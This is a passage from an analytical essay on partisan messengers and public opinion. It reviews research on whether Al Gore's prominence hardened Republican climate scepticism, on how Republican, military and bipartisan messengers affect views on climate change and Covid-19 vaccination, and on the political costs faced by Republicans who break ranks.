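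Gore was prominent by these figures, especially on the channel that many Republicans watched, but a story can feature him without letting him make his case. If a conservative presenter showed a clip of Gore and then ridiculed it, the presenter, whom viewers trusted, may have influenced them more than Gore, whom they disliked. Fox's editors also chose to give Gore so much attention. Without him, they might have picked another unpopular Democrat to represent the cause.

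### Matching news coverage to opinion polls

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested a broader version of the idea by asking whether Republicans became more sceptical after climate news began to feature more Democratic politicians.

To measure scepticism over time, Merkley and Stecula first gathered 172 poll questions on climate change from the Roper Center, an archive of American surveys. Pollsters word their questions differently, so a researcher can't treat 40 per cent on one question and 50 per cent on another as a rise. The usual solution is to compare each question only with earlier uses of the same question and then combine the changes. Merkley and Stecula built a quarterly index for 2001 to 2014 and an annual one for 1986 to 2014.

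They then used software to code news coverage for messages from politicians of each party. Between 90 and 100 per cent of the Democratic messages since the 1990s supported climate science or action to limit warming. Republican messages were much less common and less consistent. Fewer than 20 per cent cast doubt on the science while George W. Bush was president, but in Obama's second term over 40 per cent opposed the science or climate policy.

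Finally, Merkley and Stecula tested whether Democratic messages came before Republican scepticism or followed it. If the messages make Republicans sceptical, a rise in messages should come before a rise in scepticism and help to predict it, even after accounting for Republican scepticism in earlier quarters. If politicians are instead responding to public opinion, scepticism should rise first. They found that the Democratic messages came first.

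A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of climate stories with Democratic cues was associated with an increase of 0.3 standard deviations in Republican scepticism, and the same rise in hostile Republican cues with an increase of 0.4. These standard deviations measure how much a national index varied over the years. They are not comparable with the effects in survey experiments, which are measured against differences between individuals.

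A 10-point increase in Republican cues had a larger effect than the same increase in Democratic cues, but there were fewer Republican cues. In the Breakthrough Institute's essay, Merkley and Stecula report that Democratic politicians sometimes appeared in more than half of climate stories, and Republicans in recent years in less than 10 per cent. If the Democratic share rises by 30 points, the expected increase in scepticism is 0.9 standard deviations. If Republicans appear in 10 per cent of stories and 40 per cent of their messages are hostile, about 4 per cent of stories contain a hostile Republican cue, and the expected increase is about 0.16 standard deviations. This is why they emphasise the Democrats so heavily.

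The calculation depends on an accurate count of the messages Republicans heard, but the count covers only stories from major news organizations. Many Republicans also listened to conservative talk radio, read conservative websites and spoke to other Republicans, so they may have heard hostile messages from their own side far more often than the 4 per cent figure suggests.

The order of events doesn't establish the cause either. When Congress prepares a climate bill, Democrats appear in the news to promote it, and Republican voters soon learn what it might cost them. Scepticism could then rise after Democratic messages even if voters were reacting to the bill rather than the messages. The quarterly series also covers only 14 years, or 56 quarters at most, so a few unusual quarters, such as those around the 2009 bill, could affect the result considerably.

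### The 2019 experiment

To investigate the cause, Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment in 2019 with almost 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly assigned participants to six groups that saw different information about where politicians stood on climate science.

Strong Republicans who saw a Democratic cue in favour of the science scored 0.06 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of scepticism than those who saw no cue. A Republican cue against the science also raised their scepticism by 0.06, and the two cues together raised it by 0.09. When the cues indicated that both parties accepted the science, the gap between the parties' supporters neither widened significantly nor narrowed.

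The best evidence for a backlash is that strong Republicans who saw only the Democratic cue ended up more sceptical than those who saw no cue. Nicholson also found that cues from the rival party push people away from its position, but unlike his participants, these strong Republicans responded just as much to cues from their own party.

Adding the two separate effects would give 0.12, more than the 0.09 that both cues produced together. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it could also mean that the cues overlap. A Republican who reads that Democrats support climate science may guess that her own party opposes it, and then learn little more from reading that it does. On this view, she is mainly using the Democrats' position to work out her own party's, rather than recoiling from Democrats. Republican leaders' muddled messages before 2009 would have left their voters with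 few other clues.

If we assume the answers had a standard deviation of 0.3, an effect of 0.06 would be 0.2 standard deviations, and detecting it would take roughly 390 people in each group. Merkley and Stecula had just under 500 in each group, but only some of them were strong Republicans. Several of their results were therefore close enough to the usual threshold for statistical significance that a repeat of the experiment might not reproduce them.

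Mechanical Turk workers tend to be younger and more liberal than the country as a whole, and the strong Republicans among them may be unusual in other ways. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair, but the effect might be larger or smaller among other Republicans.

### How much of the evidence is about Gore

Neither the experiment nor the index of scepticism isolates Gore's effect. Merkley and Stecula measured cues from Democratic politicians in general, including Gore, who was very prominent in 2006 and 2007. If Republicans responded to any Democrat, Gore's silence would have helped only if other Democrats had also stayed out of the news. If they responded to Gore in particular, because of the 2000 election or his long association with climate change, a general measure may understate his effect.

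The experiment was also run in 2019, 13 years after the film, when nearly everyone knew where the parties stood on the climate, so a cue could add little information. Some strong Republicans may have given more sceptical answers only because the text reminded them of politicians they disliked, as people may have done in the food experiment that Coppock reanalysed. In 2006 a Republican with no firm view of the climate might have learned much more from Gore's involvement. The effect measured in the experiment could therefore be larger or smaller than Gore's effect in 2006.

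Gore's 2006 film can't have started the partisan split over climate change, though it may have sped it up. In 2001, Democrats were already 20 points more likely than Republicans to blame warming on human pollution, and Krosnick had seen the views of strong partisans move apart in 1997. Gore may still have contributed to these early differences, since he was vice president during the Kyoto debate, but he was then only one voice in the Clinton administration.

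Younger Republicans offer weak evidence about Gore's influence. Those under 30 in 2026 were at most ten years old when the film opened, and few can remember the 2000 election. Kennedy and Pula found that 48 per cent of them thought the federal government was doing too little about climate change, compared with 21 per cent of Republicans aged 50 and over. They were also more likely than older Republicans to say that humans cause warming. These differences would make sense if Gore had mainly influenced people who remember him. But younger Republicans were still far less likely than Democrats of any age to say that humans cause warming, and they have a separate reason to care about it because they will live with its consequences for longer.

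### Organised denial

The best-known alternative explanation is that conservative organizations and fossil fuel companies deliberately spread doubt about the science. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway made this case in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Guber describes how conservative foundations and think tanks began to organize in response to the threat of international environmental regulation they saw at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit. Opponents of the Kyoto Protocol then attacked climate science as well as the treaty's cost.

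In their essay for the Breakthrough Institute, Merkley and Stecula reply that few of these messages reached the public. They found that people who denied climate science appeared in no more than 25 per cent of news articles on the subject between 1984 and 2014. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16 per cent of their messages denied the science, mostly around the time of Kyoto. Stories that emphasised scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45 per cent of coverage in 1997 to about 10 per cent in 2014. Republican opinion changed most after the campaign's peak.

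They do not treat their two sets of figures carefully enough. They take an upper limit of 25 per cent as evidence that deniers got little hearing, but regard Gore's 17 per cent of newspaper stories in 2007 as a heavy focus. The figures cover different periods and sets of outlets, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, if 17 per cent is enough to change Republicans' minds, a share approaching 25 per cent would almost certainly matter too.

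Organised denial could also have worked without much news coverage. A think tank can brief a senator, pay for a book or threaten to support his opponent in a primary, and the senator then tells voters that the science is unsettled. A study of news stories would attribute that message to the senator. Merkley and Stecula accept that the denial campaign may have had an important influence on Republican officeholders. If it did, organised denial and politicians' statements are two stages of the same explanation.

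### The cost of the remedies

Some Republicans may have doubted the science because they disliked the proposed remedies. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this "solution aversion" in 2014. In one of their experiments, people read a scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise, along with a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 55 per cent accepted a rise at least as large as the statement predicted when the remedy relied on the free market, compared with 22 per cent when it was government regulation. The experiment was small, so the true difference may be much less than 33 points, but the messenger's party could not have produced it.

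Part of what looks like a reaction to Gore could be a reaction to the policies linked to his warning. He asked for large cuts in emissions, and his party proposed government limits to achieve them. A Republican who became more sceptical in 2007 may have disliked Gore, the limits or both. Researchers can't use opinion polls to separate these explanations, because Gore delivered both the warning and the demand for cuts.

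Solution aversion helps explain why the parties agreed on earlier environmental problems. Acid rain came from a limited number of power plants, while nearly everyone burns fossil fuels. Guber cites the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Richard Gale, who warned in 1974, two years before Gore first won a seat in Congress, that business would resist environmental protection once its costs became clear.

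Many Republicans nevertheless support some forms of action. Kennedy and Pula found that 54 per cent wanted the United States to take part in international efforts on climate change, although only 22 per cent thought warming was harming Americans a great deal or quite a bit. Dislike of the remedies is probably not the whole explanation, since more Republicans supported an international effort than believed that people were already suffering.

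### The recession

Concern about the climate fell across the United States around the time of the recession. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" dropped to 25 per cent in 2011, and the share who blamed human pollution for warming fell to a low of 50 per cent in 2010. Between 2006 and 2010, the share who thought the news exaggerated the problem rose from 30 to 48 per cent. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal argued in 2012 that the economy was largely responsible, because people who fear for their jobs worry less about distant problems.

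The recession could explain the dip, but it can't by itself explain a lasting split between the parties. Democrats and Republicans both lost jobs, and the economy had recovered by 2017. That year, worry among Democrats reached its highest level since at least 2000, while Norman found Republicans still 11 points below their 2000 level.

In a 2012 article, Robert Brulle and colleagues compared several influences on public concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. The state of the economy and messages from political leaders mattered most. Extreme weather had no measurable effect, and efforts to publicise the science had very little. The results support Merkley and Stecula's emphasis on politicians, but point to a larger role for the recession in the fall in concern during those years.

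### Republican politicians and the wider division

Republican leaders had begun to oppose climate policy before Gore's film. Guber reports that by 2002 political consultants were coaching Republican candidates on how to do so without offending voters. By 2016, 182 members of Congress, all Republicans, denied global warming or questioned whether humans caused it. When Mitt Romney, later the party's presidential candidate, said he accepted the basic science, critics warned him that his position was "political suicide".

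Merkley and Stecula's estimates are consistent with Republican politicians having played a large role in the split, since each hostile Republican message was associated with slightly more scepticism than each Democratic one. Republican leaders could also have responded to Gore differently. In 2008, McCain criticised his rivals on many subjects but supported a cap on emissions. If most of his colleagues had done the same, Republican voters would have heard from their own side that they could dislike Gore and still accept the science.

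The parties were also moving apart on issues Gore had little to do with. According to Gallup, the gap on whether the federal government has too much power grew by 44 points after 2002. The gap on immigration grew by 29 points after 2003, and the gap on stricter gun laws grew by 28 points between 2001 and 2016. The gap in worry about global warming grew by 35 points, which is large but not exceptional.

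In Norman's figures for 2017, Democrats were 48 points more likely than Republicans to worry a great deal about global warming, 35 points more likely to worry a great deal about air pollution, 31 about the extinction of species and 28 about polluted drinking water. So most of the gap on climate also appears on problems that have no messenger as famous as Gore. The remaining 13 to 20 points could reflect his prominence, but also the higher cost of cutting emissions and the campaign against climate science.

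Guber cites a 2015 Pew survey which found that the left was more likely than the right to see climate change as a major threat in Britain, Germany, Canada and Australia, as in the United States. Voters in those four countries had less reason to associate climate change with the leader of a party they opposed. Some split would therefore probably have opened in the United States even without Gore, and he would have widened it or made it happen sooner.

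### What the film achieved

The film could have made Republicans less worried about climate change and still have been worth making. As a hypothetical example, suppose it raised the share of Democrats who worried by 10 percentage points and lowered the share of Republicans who did by 4. The partisan gap would widen by 14 points, but more Americans would worry than before. A growing gap is therefore not enough to tell whether Gore did more harm than good.

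Jessica Nolan (2010) found that people who watched *An Inconvenient Truth* learned more about the causes of global warming, became more concerned and were more willing to reduce their own emissions. In a second study, she found that this willingness did not necessarily lead to action. Her findings cover only people who saw the film, and most Republicans who heard about Gore probably never did. The film may have persuaded its viewers while news reports about Gore annoyed people who had not seen it.

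Grant Jacobsen (2011) studied the film's effect on behaviour rather than stated intentions by examining purchases of carbon offsets, which are payments to reduce emissions elsewhere to compensate for one's own. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50 per cent in areas within ten miles of a cinema that showed it, relative to areas further away. Purchases in the two groups of areas had followed similar patterns at other times, which makes it likely that the film caused the increase. Few people buy offsets, so the increase still involved only a small part of the public. Jacobsen also found little evidence that those who bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later.

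Gore had drawn a great deal of attention to climate change, but many people still had little scientific understanding with which to judge what he told them. Guber cites a 2010 Yale survey in which a majority of Americans wrongly thought that aerosol cans contributed to climate change, and 49 per cent blamed the space programme. Gore later tried to make the messenger less partisan by paying for adverts that paired political rivals.

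### The advocate's own emissions

Gore's critics cited his personal energy use as well as his party. In February 2007, just after the film won its Academy Award, a conservative think tank in Tennessee said publicly that his house used more than 20 times as much electricity as the average American home. His office replied that he bought renewable power and offset his emissions.

An advocate's large house may affect how much listeners believe his warnings about climate change, although it has no bearing on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet. Listeners may expect someone who sincerely fears climate change to use less energy. Giving up flying is a costly effort of the kind that Lupia and McCubbins thought could make a speaker believable. An advocate who asks others to make sacrifices but makes none himself gives them a reason to suspect his sincerity or his judgment.

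Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested whether a climate researcher's personal carbon footprint affects how people respond to the researcher's advice, in two large online surveys published in 2016. Participants read a researcher's advice about saving energy at home, flying less and using public transport, with a randomly varied description of the researcher's own footprint. A large footprint greatly reduced the researcher's credibility and made participants less willing to follow the advice, whether or not they thought climate change was important.

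In 2019 the same three researchers reported that communicators' large carbon footprints also reduced support for the public policies they recommended. Communicators who had once used a lot of energy but had since cut back recovered much of their credibility. Listeners seem to have cared more about whether advocates currently followed their own advice than about whether they always had.

These experiments measured listeners' intentions, their support for policies and their trust in the adviser, but not whether they believed that humans are warming the planet. A listener may accept the physics and still decide that a frequent flyer has no right to tell her to take the train. The adviser was also a climate researcher with no declared party, unlike Gore. Three-quarters of Republicans already disliked Gore in 2006, before the story about his electricity appeared, so living in a smaller house might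 have removed one of their reasons to distrust him but left the others.

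## When the warning comes from the listener's own party

Republicans who distrust Al Gore might believe a fellow Republican who gave the same warning. Campaigners have acted on this idea for years, recruiting conservatives, generals and evangelical Christians to talk about climate change. Two explanations of why it might work differ on whom such a messenger should persuade.

### Loyalty, sincerity and suspicion

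One explanation is that a warning from a leading Republican gives his party's voters less reason for identity-protective cognition, because it shows them that a good Republican can hold this view. If so, he should persuade Republicans but have no special advantage among Democrats, and he should be most persuasive when many others in his party agree with him.

The other explanation is that listeners believe him because he is arguing against his own interest and may lose donors, allies and even his seat. If so, he should also persuade Democrats and independents, and he should be most convincing when almost no one else in his party is giving the same warning.

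Republicans may decide that a Republican who warns them of an existential risk is no longer one of them. They have a label for such people, "RINO", short for "Republican in name only". In the 1980s José Marques and other social psychologists found that people often judge a badly behaved member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who behaves the same way. They called this the black sheep effect.

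Even a little suspicion that a messenger has changed sides can greatly weaken his warning. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a messenger who stood to lose by giving the warning raised a listener's belief in a danger from 10 to 47 per cent. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that he has changed sides and would probably give the warning whether or not the danger was real, her belief rises only to 28 per cent. If she puts that chance at three in ten, it rises only to 17 per cent. She expects almost no false alarms from a loyal party member, so even a small chance that he has changed sides accounts for most of the false alarms she expects.

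Something similar may have happened when Pope Francis called for action on climate change in a 2015 letter to Catholics. Nan Li and colleagues reported the following year that conservative Catholics who knew of the letter tended to find the pope less credible on the subject. Their survey can't prove that the letter caused this, but it suggests that people may lower their opinion of a religious leader rather than disagree with their political allies.

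### Republicans who contradict a Republican

The political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs tested whether Republicans are especially good at correcting false claims about the climate. In The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science* (2018), they summarise two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a pilot with 970 participants and a main experiment with 1,338.

In the main experiment, all participants read an article in which Senator Jim Inhofe denied that humans were warming the planet. The article ended there for one group, but for the others it went on to report criticism of Inhofe by climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. All the critics cited the same evidence, and each critical version ended with the same quotation about deferring to experts when over 90 per cent of them agree. The quotation came from Chris Christie, the Republican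 governor of New Jersey, but the researchers attributed it to a climate scientist, a Democratic senator or a less famous Republican congressman.

Republicans and independents were most likely to accept climate science after reading the Republicans' criticism. The advantage over scientists was largest, at up to 15 per cent, on the question of how serious climate change was. Democrats also agreed more with climate science when a Republican corrected Inhofe than when a Democrat did.

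Sincerity can explain why Democrats responded better to a Republican, but shared loyalty can't. UConn's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* suggests that these Republicans were persuasive because they were taking a position that could hurt them.

Only a fifth of the participants were Republicans, with fewer than 70 reading each version of the article. Democrats happened to make up 47 per cent of those who read the Republican correction, compared with 36 to 39 per cent of the other groups. This imbalance could have raised the overall average for that version, so the comparisons within each party are more reliable.

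The pilot suggests roughly how large the effects are. The table shows Republicans' average answers on a ten-point scale after they read an article in which Senator Mitch McConnell rejected climate science.

| Who corrected McConnell | Republicans in group | The climate is changing | Humans affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 56 | 6.39 | 5.45 |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 46 | 7.20 | 5.59 |
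| Democratic politicians | 49 | 6.51 | 5.49 |
| Republican politicians | 64 | 7.61 | 6.23 |

The Republican politicians raised belief in climate change by 1.2 points, about half a standard deviation, which is large for a few sentences of text. They outperformed the scientists' panel by only 0.4 points, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. Republicans mostly dismissed what the Democrats said, but there was no backlash. The pilot used each messenger's real words, so the wording may explain some of these differences.

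Neither experiment included people who had read nothing. The results therefore show that a Republican can undo some of the effect of another Republican's denial, but not that he can make people more worried than they were to begin with.

### Party leaders, generals and scientists

*The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) tested warnings that did not follow a denial. It also examined whether a messenger is more effective on his own subject. Teresa Myers and colleagues had found in 2012 that describing climate change as a threat to national security angered people who doubted it, and they suspected that the message needed a more suitable messenger.

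Bolsen and his colleagues recruited 1,850 people through Mechanical Turk in July 2018. Each read an appeal to cut greenhouse gas emissions that warned either of rising seas, droughts and wildfires or of mass migration and wars over land or water. The appeal came from Republican leaders in Congress, Democratic leaders in Congress, military leaders, climate scientists or unnamed "groups".

The table shows how each named messenger changed Republicans' answers, compared with the same appeal from unnamed groups. Participants rated the threat to the environment or to national security from 1 to 5, and their agreement that human-caused climate change is a hoax from 1 to 7.

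| Messenger | Environmental appeal: threat | Environmental appeal: hoax | Security appeal: threat | Security appeal: hoax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican leaders | +0.50 | −0.16 | +0.22 | −0.51 |
| Military leaders | +0.17 | +0.54 | +0.47 | −0.61 |
| Climate scientists | +0.05 | +0.43 | +0.12 | −0.06 |
| Democratic leaders | −0.10 | +0.60 | +0.19 | −0.29 |

Appeals from Republican leaders made Republicans more worried about the environment, and appeals from military leaders made them more worried about security. The environmental appeal from Democratic leaders barely changed how Republicans rated the threat, but it made them more likely to call climate change a hoax. That looks like a backlash, though the Democrats' security appeal seems, if anything, to have made Republicans less likely to call it a hoax.

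Such inconsistencies are common when groups are small, and these groups averaged fewer than 60 Republicans each. Four messengers, two appeals and seven questions made 56 comparisons among Republicans. Bolsen and colleagues marked 14 of them as significant, but their test was lenient enough that about 11 would have counted as significant even if no messenger had any effect.

The evidence for Republican leaders is stronger than for the other messengers. Five of their 14 comparisons passed the test, all in the direction of accepting climate science. Chance alone would produce one or two. In one of the five, Republicans who read the leaders' security appeal were less inclined to think that politics drives climate research, by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

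Surprisingly, across the whole sample, people who read the security appeal from climate scientists were less sure that climate change was happening, and less inclined to support laws on renewable energy, than people who read the same appeal from unnamed groups. Readers may have felt that the scientists were speaking outside their field. Democrats hardly responded to any messenger, because most already gave answers close to the top of the scale.

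### Adverts and tailored messages

People usually see political messages more than once and are not surveyed straight afterwards. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) came closer to these conditions by running online video adverts for a month, aimed at Republicans in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included a retired Air Force general and an evangelical Christian climate scientist. In a study of 1,600 people, the campaign produced a rise of several percentage points in Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, harmful and caused by humans.

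Goldberg's team measured the effect of the whole campaign, so their result doesn't show how much the speakers contributed. *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged*, Rode and Ditto's review of experiments, describes another field trial that succeeded in a conservative region with television adverts about the local effects of climate change. Repetition and well-chosen material may therefore matter as much as the choice of speaker.

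Kelly Fielding and colleagues (2020) studied the messenger's party separately from the values a message appealed to. Republican messengers helped win Republican support for climate policy. Similarly, in an experiment by Phillip Ehret, Leaf Van Boven and David Sherman, Republicans were more likely to support a climate ballot measure when Republican leaders endorsed it. The endorsement seemed to work largely by convincing them that other Republicans supported the measure too, as the loyalty explanation predicts.

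Jack Zhou's *Boomerangs versus Javelins* (2016) reported more discouraging results. His messages presented climate change in ways that might appeal to Republicans, but they tended to leave Republicans unmoved or push them further away. Zhou focused mainly on framing, so his results are a reason for caution about tailored messages in general, but provide less evidence about whether a Republican would do better than a Democrat with the same text.

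### Trump and the Covid-19 vaccines

Nearly all of these climate studies measured what people said. Vaccination against Covid-19 allows a better test, because researchers can count how many people get a dose. It also divided the parties. By October 2021, 91 per cent of Democrats but only 62 per cent of Republicans had been vaccinated, although Donald Trump's administration had paid to speed up the vaccines' development.

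Pink, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, ran an experiment with 1,480 Republicans. Some saw prominent Republicans, including Trump in a video of a speech, endorse the vaccine. Others saw an endorsement from the Democratic Party, and a comparison group saw neither. Among the unvaccinated, intentions to get vaccinated were 5.7 per cent higher with the Republican endorsement than in the comparison group, and 7.0 per cent higher than with the Democratic endorsement.

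The Democratic endorsement therefore had little effect on people's own intentions to get vaccinated. But it made them less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated, which Pink and colleagues regard as a backlash.

The results fit the loyalty explanation better than the sincerity one. The more participants thought Republican politicians would want them to get vaccinated, the more they intended to, and this belief statistically accounted for the endorsement's effect. James Druckman, one of the researchers, says in Northwestern's *Want to vaccinate more Americans* (2021) that respondents said they followed the Republicans because they would do as they were told.

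*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele et al., 2021) reports a smaller experiment with 387 unvaccinated people who had voted for Trump. Those who watched a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine were 85 per cent more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked about getting vaccinated. With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller.

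The largest set of experiments is less encouraging. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments that surveyed 85,191 people between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, participants read about a hypothetical one that might arrive within weeks through fast-track approval. News that Trump endorsed it raised intentions to take it among strong Republicans but lowered them among Democrats, and the overall average fell by 9 percentage points. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on infectious diseases, raised the average by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

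Democrats had responded well to the Republicans who corrected Inhofe, but Trump repelled them, probably because they thought he was acting out of self-interest. He was seeking re-election the following month, and a quick vaccine would have helped him. Democrats might have thought a Republican who spoke up about the climate was making a sacrifice. A warning that helps the messenger's own campaign may still reassure his party's voters, but it gives everyone else little reason to believe him.

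By spring 2021, even Republicans were harder to persuade. Baxter-King and colleagues tested endorsements again on 7,249 unvaccinated people and found that they either made no difference or lowered intentions to get vaccinated. President Joe Biden's endorsement lowered intentions by about 10 points, with no clear difference between Republicans and Democrats. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy*, a randomized trial from April 2021, found only mixed evidence that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives. About half of American adults had received a dose by then, so those still unvaccinated were more resistant than the public had been in 2020.

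That can't be the whole reason, because Robertson's participants were unvaccinated Trump voters and still responded to a video from the same spring. But they watched Trump make his case, as did some of Pink's participants, while Baxter-King's respondents only read that he had endorsed the vaccine. A full argument may have worked where a name alone did not, as with the recorded speeches on immigration.

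Baxter-King and colleagues had more consistent results with plain information. In late 2022, a short text about an expected winter surge and the protection boosters gave raised intentions to get a booster by more than 8 points, with similar increases among Republicans and Democrats. Some of the other information they tested had almost no effect, but none of it had clearly different effects on the two parties.

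### Counting vaccinations

Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, measured vaccinations rather than intentions to get vaccinated. They made a 27-second advert from news clips, in which Trump told Fox News that he would recommend the vaccine to people who didn't want it, many of whom had voted for him. In October 2021 they spent just under $100,000 to show it on YouTube in 1,014 randomly chosen counties where fewer than half of residents were vaccinated. The advert appeared 11.6 million times and reached about 6 million people. YouTube placed it most often on the Fox News channel.

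Trump was a sensible choice of messenger for this audience. In a survey by the same researchers, 40 per cent of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in his advice about the vaccine. Only 23 per cent had that much confidence in their own doctor, and 11 per cent in the scientific community.

The average county that received the advert recorded 103 more first doses than similar counties that did not. This adds up to 104,036 vaccinations, or slightly more than one for each dollar spent. Larsen and colleagues calculate that the campaign might have prevented 839 deaths, at $115 each, if everyone who had a first dose completed the course, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

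The estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error is 79 doses per county, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 52 fewer doses to 257 more. Larsen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.097 from a one-tailed test, which can detect only an increase, whereas an ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.19. They argue that the one-tailed test is reasonable because a pro-vaccine advert could hardly reduce vaccination among people who had mostly refused it. But Baxter-King found that some endorsements did reduce unvaccinated people's intentions to get vaccinated.

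The central estimate also seems rather high. It implies that the advert led about one viewer in 58 to get vaccinated, although only 12 per cent of viewers in the average county watched it to the end. Advertising usually has tiny effects on what people do. The advert may well have worked but produced far fewer than 104,000 vaccinations. It could still have been good value, because at the lower end of the 90 per cent confidence interval each dose would have cost about $59, less than the $68 and $82 that researchers have estimated for state vaccine lotteries.

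The advert seems to have worked least well where Trump was most popular. Its estimated effect was 259 doses larger in counties where he had won less than 69.4 per cent of the vote in 2016 than in the more strongly pro-Trump counties. The average effect was 103 doses, which implies little or no gain in the more pro-Trump counties. The difference is uncertain, but it fits with the reaction at Trump's own events that autumn, when crowds of his strongest supporters booed him for recommending the vaccine. They could hardly have dismissed him as a Republican in name only, and they apparently remained loyal to him while rejecting his advice.

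The trial tested only this advert, so it can't show that Trump was the reason it worked. Larsen and colleagues accept that a good advert without a politician might have worked just as well.

### Choosing a messenger

A famous leader can sway a party's voters more than a little-known member can. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) found that many Republicans would support either a liberal or a conservative policy when they learned that Trump supported it, an effect few senators could have had. But Democrats have strong feelings about a president and may have none about a Republican congressman they have never heard of, so the congressman can give a warning without provoking them.

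The Republican leaders in Bolsen's experiment were unnamed. That avoids any dislike of particular people, but a sceptical reader may wonder who these leaders are and whether they exist. Real Republicans who warned about the climate would also face replies from their colleagues, which none of the messengers in these experiments faced.

People may accept a warning from their own side without supporting the remedy. The Republican leaders' security appeal greatly reduced Republicans' suspicion that politics drives climate research, but it had little effect on their support for renewable energy laws. The leaders' environmental appeal raised that support by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but this result barely met the researchers' lenient threshold for statistical significance.

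Repetition probably matters too. In Larsen's trial, the gap between counties with and without the advert was small at first, grew near the end of the campaign and peaked at around 100 doses per county in the following two weeks. Viewers may have needed to see Trump several times, or to find a convenient day for an appointment. Some counties also reported their vaccinations late. An experiment that shows people one paragraph and questions them a minute later could miss a gradual change, or pick up an immediate reaction that soon fades.

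A messenger's advantage also depends on what his party already thinks. If the Republican Party has no position on engineered viruses, a Republican senator who warns about them isn't going against his party, so listeners have no special reason to think him sincere. He can still make the subject respectable for other Republicans, but his effect on a new danger may be smaller than the climate and vaccine experiments suggest.

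### Bob Inglis and the price of breaking ranks

Bob Inglis, a conservative Republican and former congressman from South Carolina, has said he dismissed climate change for years because Al Gore believed in it. His son urged him to take the environment more seriously, and he changed his mind after visiting Antarctica with a congressional committee and hearing scientists explain the evidence. In 2009 he proposed a tax on carbon dioxide, with an equal cut in payroll taxes so the government would not grow.

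The following year he lost renomination to Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor, by more than two to one. Benegal and Scruggs cite his defeat as an example of what Republicans risk when they speak out on the climate.

Inglis also angered Republican voters on issues other than climate change. He had voted for the 2008 bank rescue, opposed President Bush's decision to send more troops to Iraq, and supported a formal rebuke of Joe Wilson, a fellow South Carolina Republican who had shouted "You lie!" at President Obama. The Tea Party movement was also at its height. Inglis has called climate change his most enduring heresy, but nobody can say whether he would have kept his seat if he had held a different view on it.

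Even if the exact reason for Inglis's defeat is unclear, politicians who believe he lost his seat because of his position on the climate have a reason to keep quiet. Their silence leaves the next Republican who speaks up just as isolated. Lindsey Graham, a senator from the same state, worked with Democrats on a climate bill but withdrew his support in April 2010, two months before Inglis's defeat. Graham won re-election in 2014 and 2020.

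Carlos Curbelo, a Republican congressman from Florida, proposed a carbon tax in July 2018 and lost his seat to a Democrat that November, so his own party's voters did not punish him as they had punished Inglis. His district usually preferred Democrats for president, which gave him a reason to speak out about the climate but also made his seat hard to keep. The Republicans with the most to gain from giving such a warning may therefore be among the least likely to stay in Congress.

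Organizations that could pay for these messages may be reluctant too. Steve Greene, one of the researchers on the YouTube trial, says in NC State's *How Partisan Politics Could Help Public Health* (2023) that his team discussed a larger campaign for booster doses with social media and pharmaceutical companies. The companies were very hesitant to work with a campaign that had Trump as its messenger, although he had publicly promoted boosters.

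Benegal and Scruggs concluded that more Republicans in Congress would have to speak up to narrow the gap between the parties. Each additional one would take less of a risk and so give listeners less proof of his sincerity, but he would also make it easier for other Republicans to agree without seeming disloyal. A politician who waits until he has retired avoids the risk, but by then he has no vote in Congress and his party's voters may no longer see him as a leader.

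## When both parties give the warning together

A cross-party message is a claim that well-known figures from rival parties endorse together. A Republican who warns about climate change on his own may look like a defector. If a well-known Democrat joins him in the warning, he may look even more like one, or the two may persuade people whom neither could reach alone.

### What a second party adds

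When one Republican senator warns about an engineered virus, Republican listeners learn that at least one member of their party believes in the danger. They don't learn what Democrats think, and Democrats may wonder what he hopes to gain. When he and a Democratic senator give the warning together, both audiences learn that the claim isn't tied to either party, so people can repeat it without sounding like the other party or helping it.

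When leaders of both parties give a warning together, their supporters also have no leader to follow in rejecting it. Cohen's students could oppose a welfare plan because nearly all their party's politicians opposed it, and they would have had no such guidance if leaders on both sides had supported the plan. But this depends on other politicians not contradicting the warning, and two senators who hold a joint press conference can't stop their colleagues from doing so.

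Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Republican listener gives the Republican senator's warning a likelihood ratio of 3. She gives the Democrat's a ratio of 1, because she expects Democrats to ask for regulation whether or not the danger is real. The joint warning has a ratio of 3 × 1, or 3, which raises her belief from 10 to 25 per cent, as the Republican's warning alone would have. A Democratic listener with the opposite view of the two senators also reaches 25 per cent. If only one senator had spoken, one of these listeners would have stayed at 10 per cent.

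The joint ratio could also be higher than 3, because anyone who wants to explain away the warning needs a motive other than party advantage, one that both rivals share. On the other hand, the Republican listener may dislike the Democrat so much that his presence counts against the claim. People who distrust both parties may suspect that the senators agree because the same donors fund both, much as some Americans in Cook and Lewandowsky's model expected scientists to collude.

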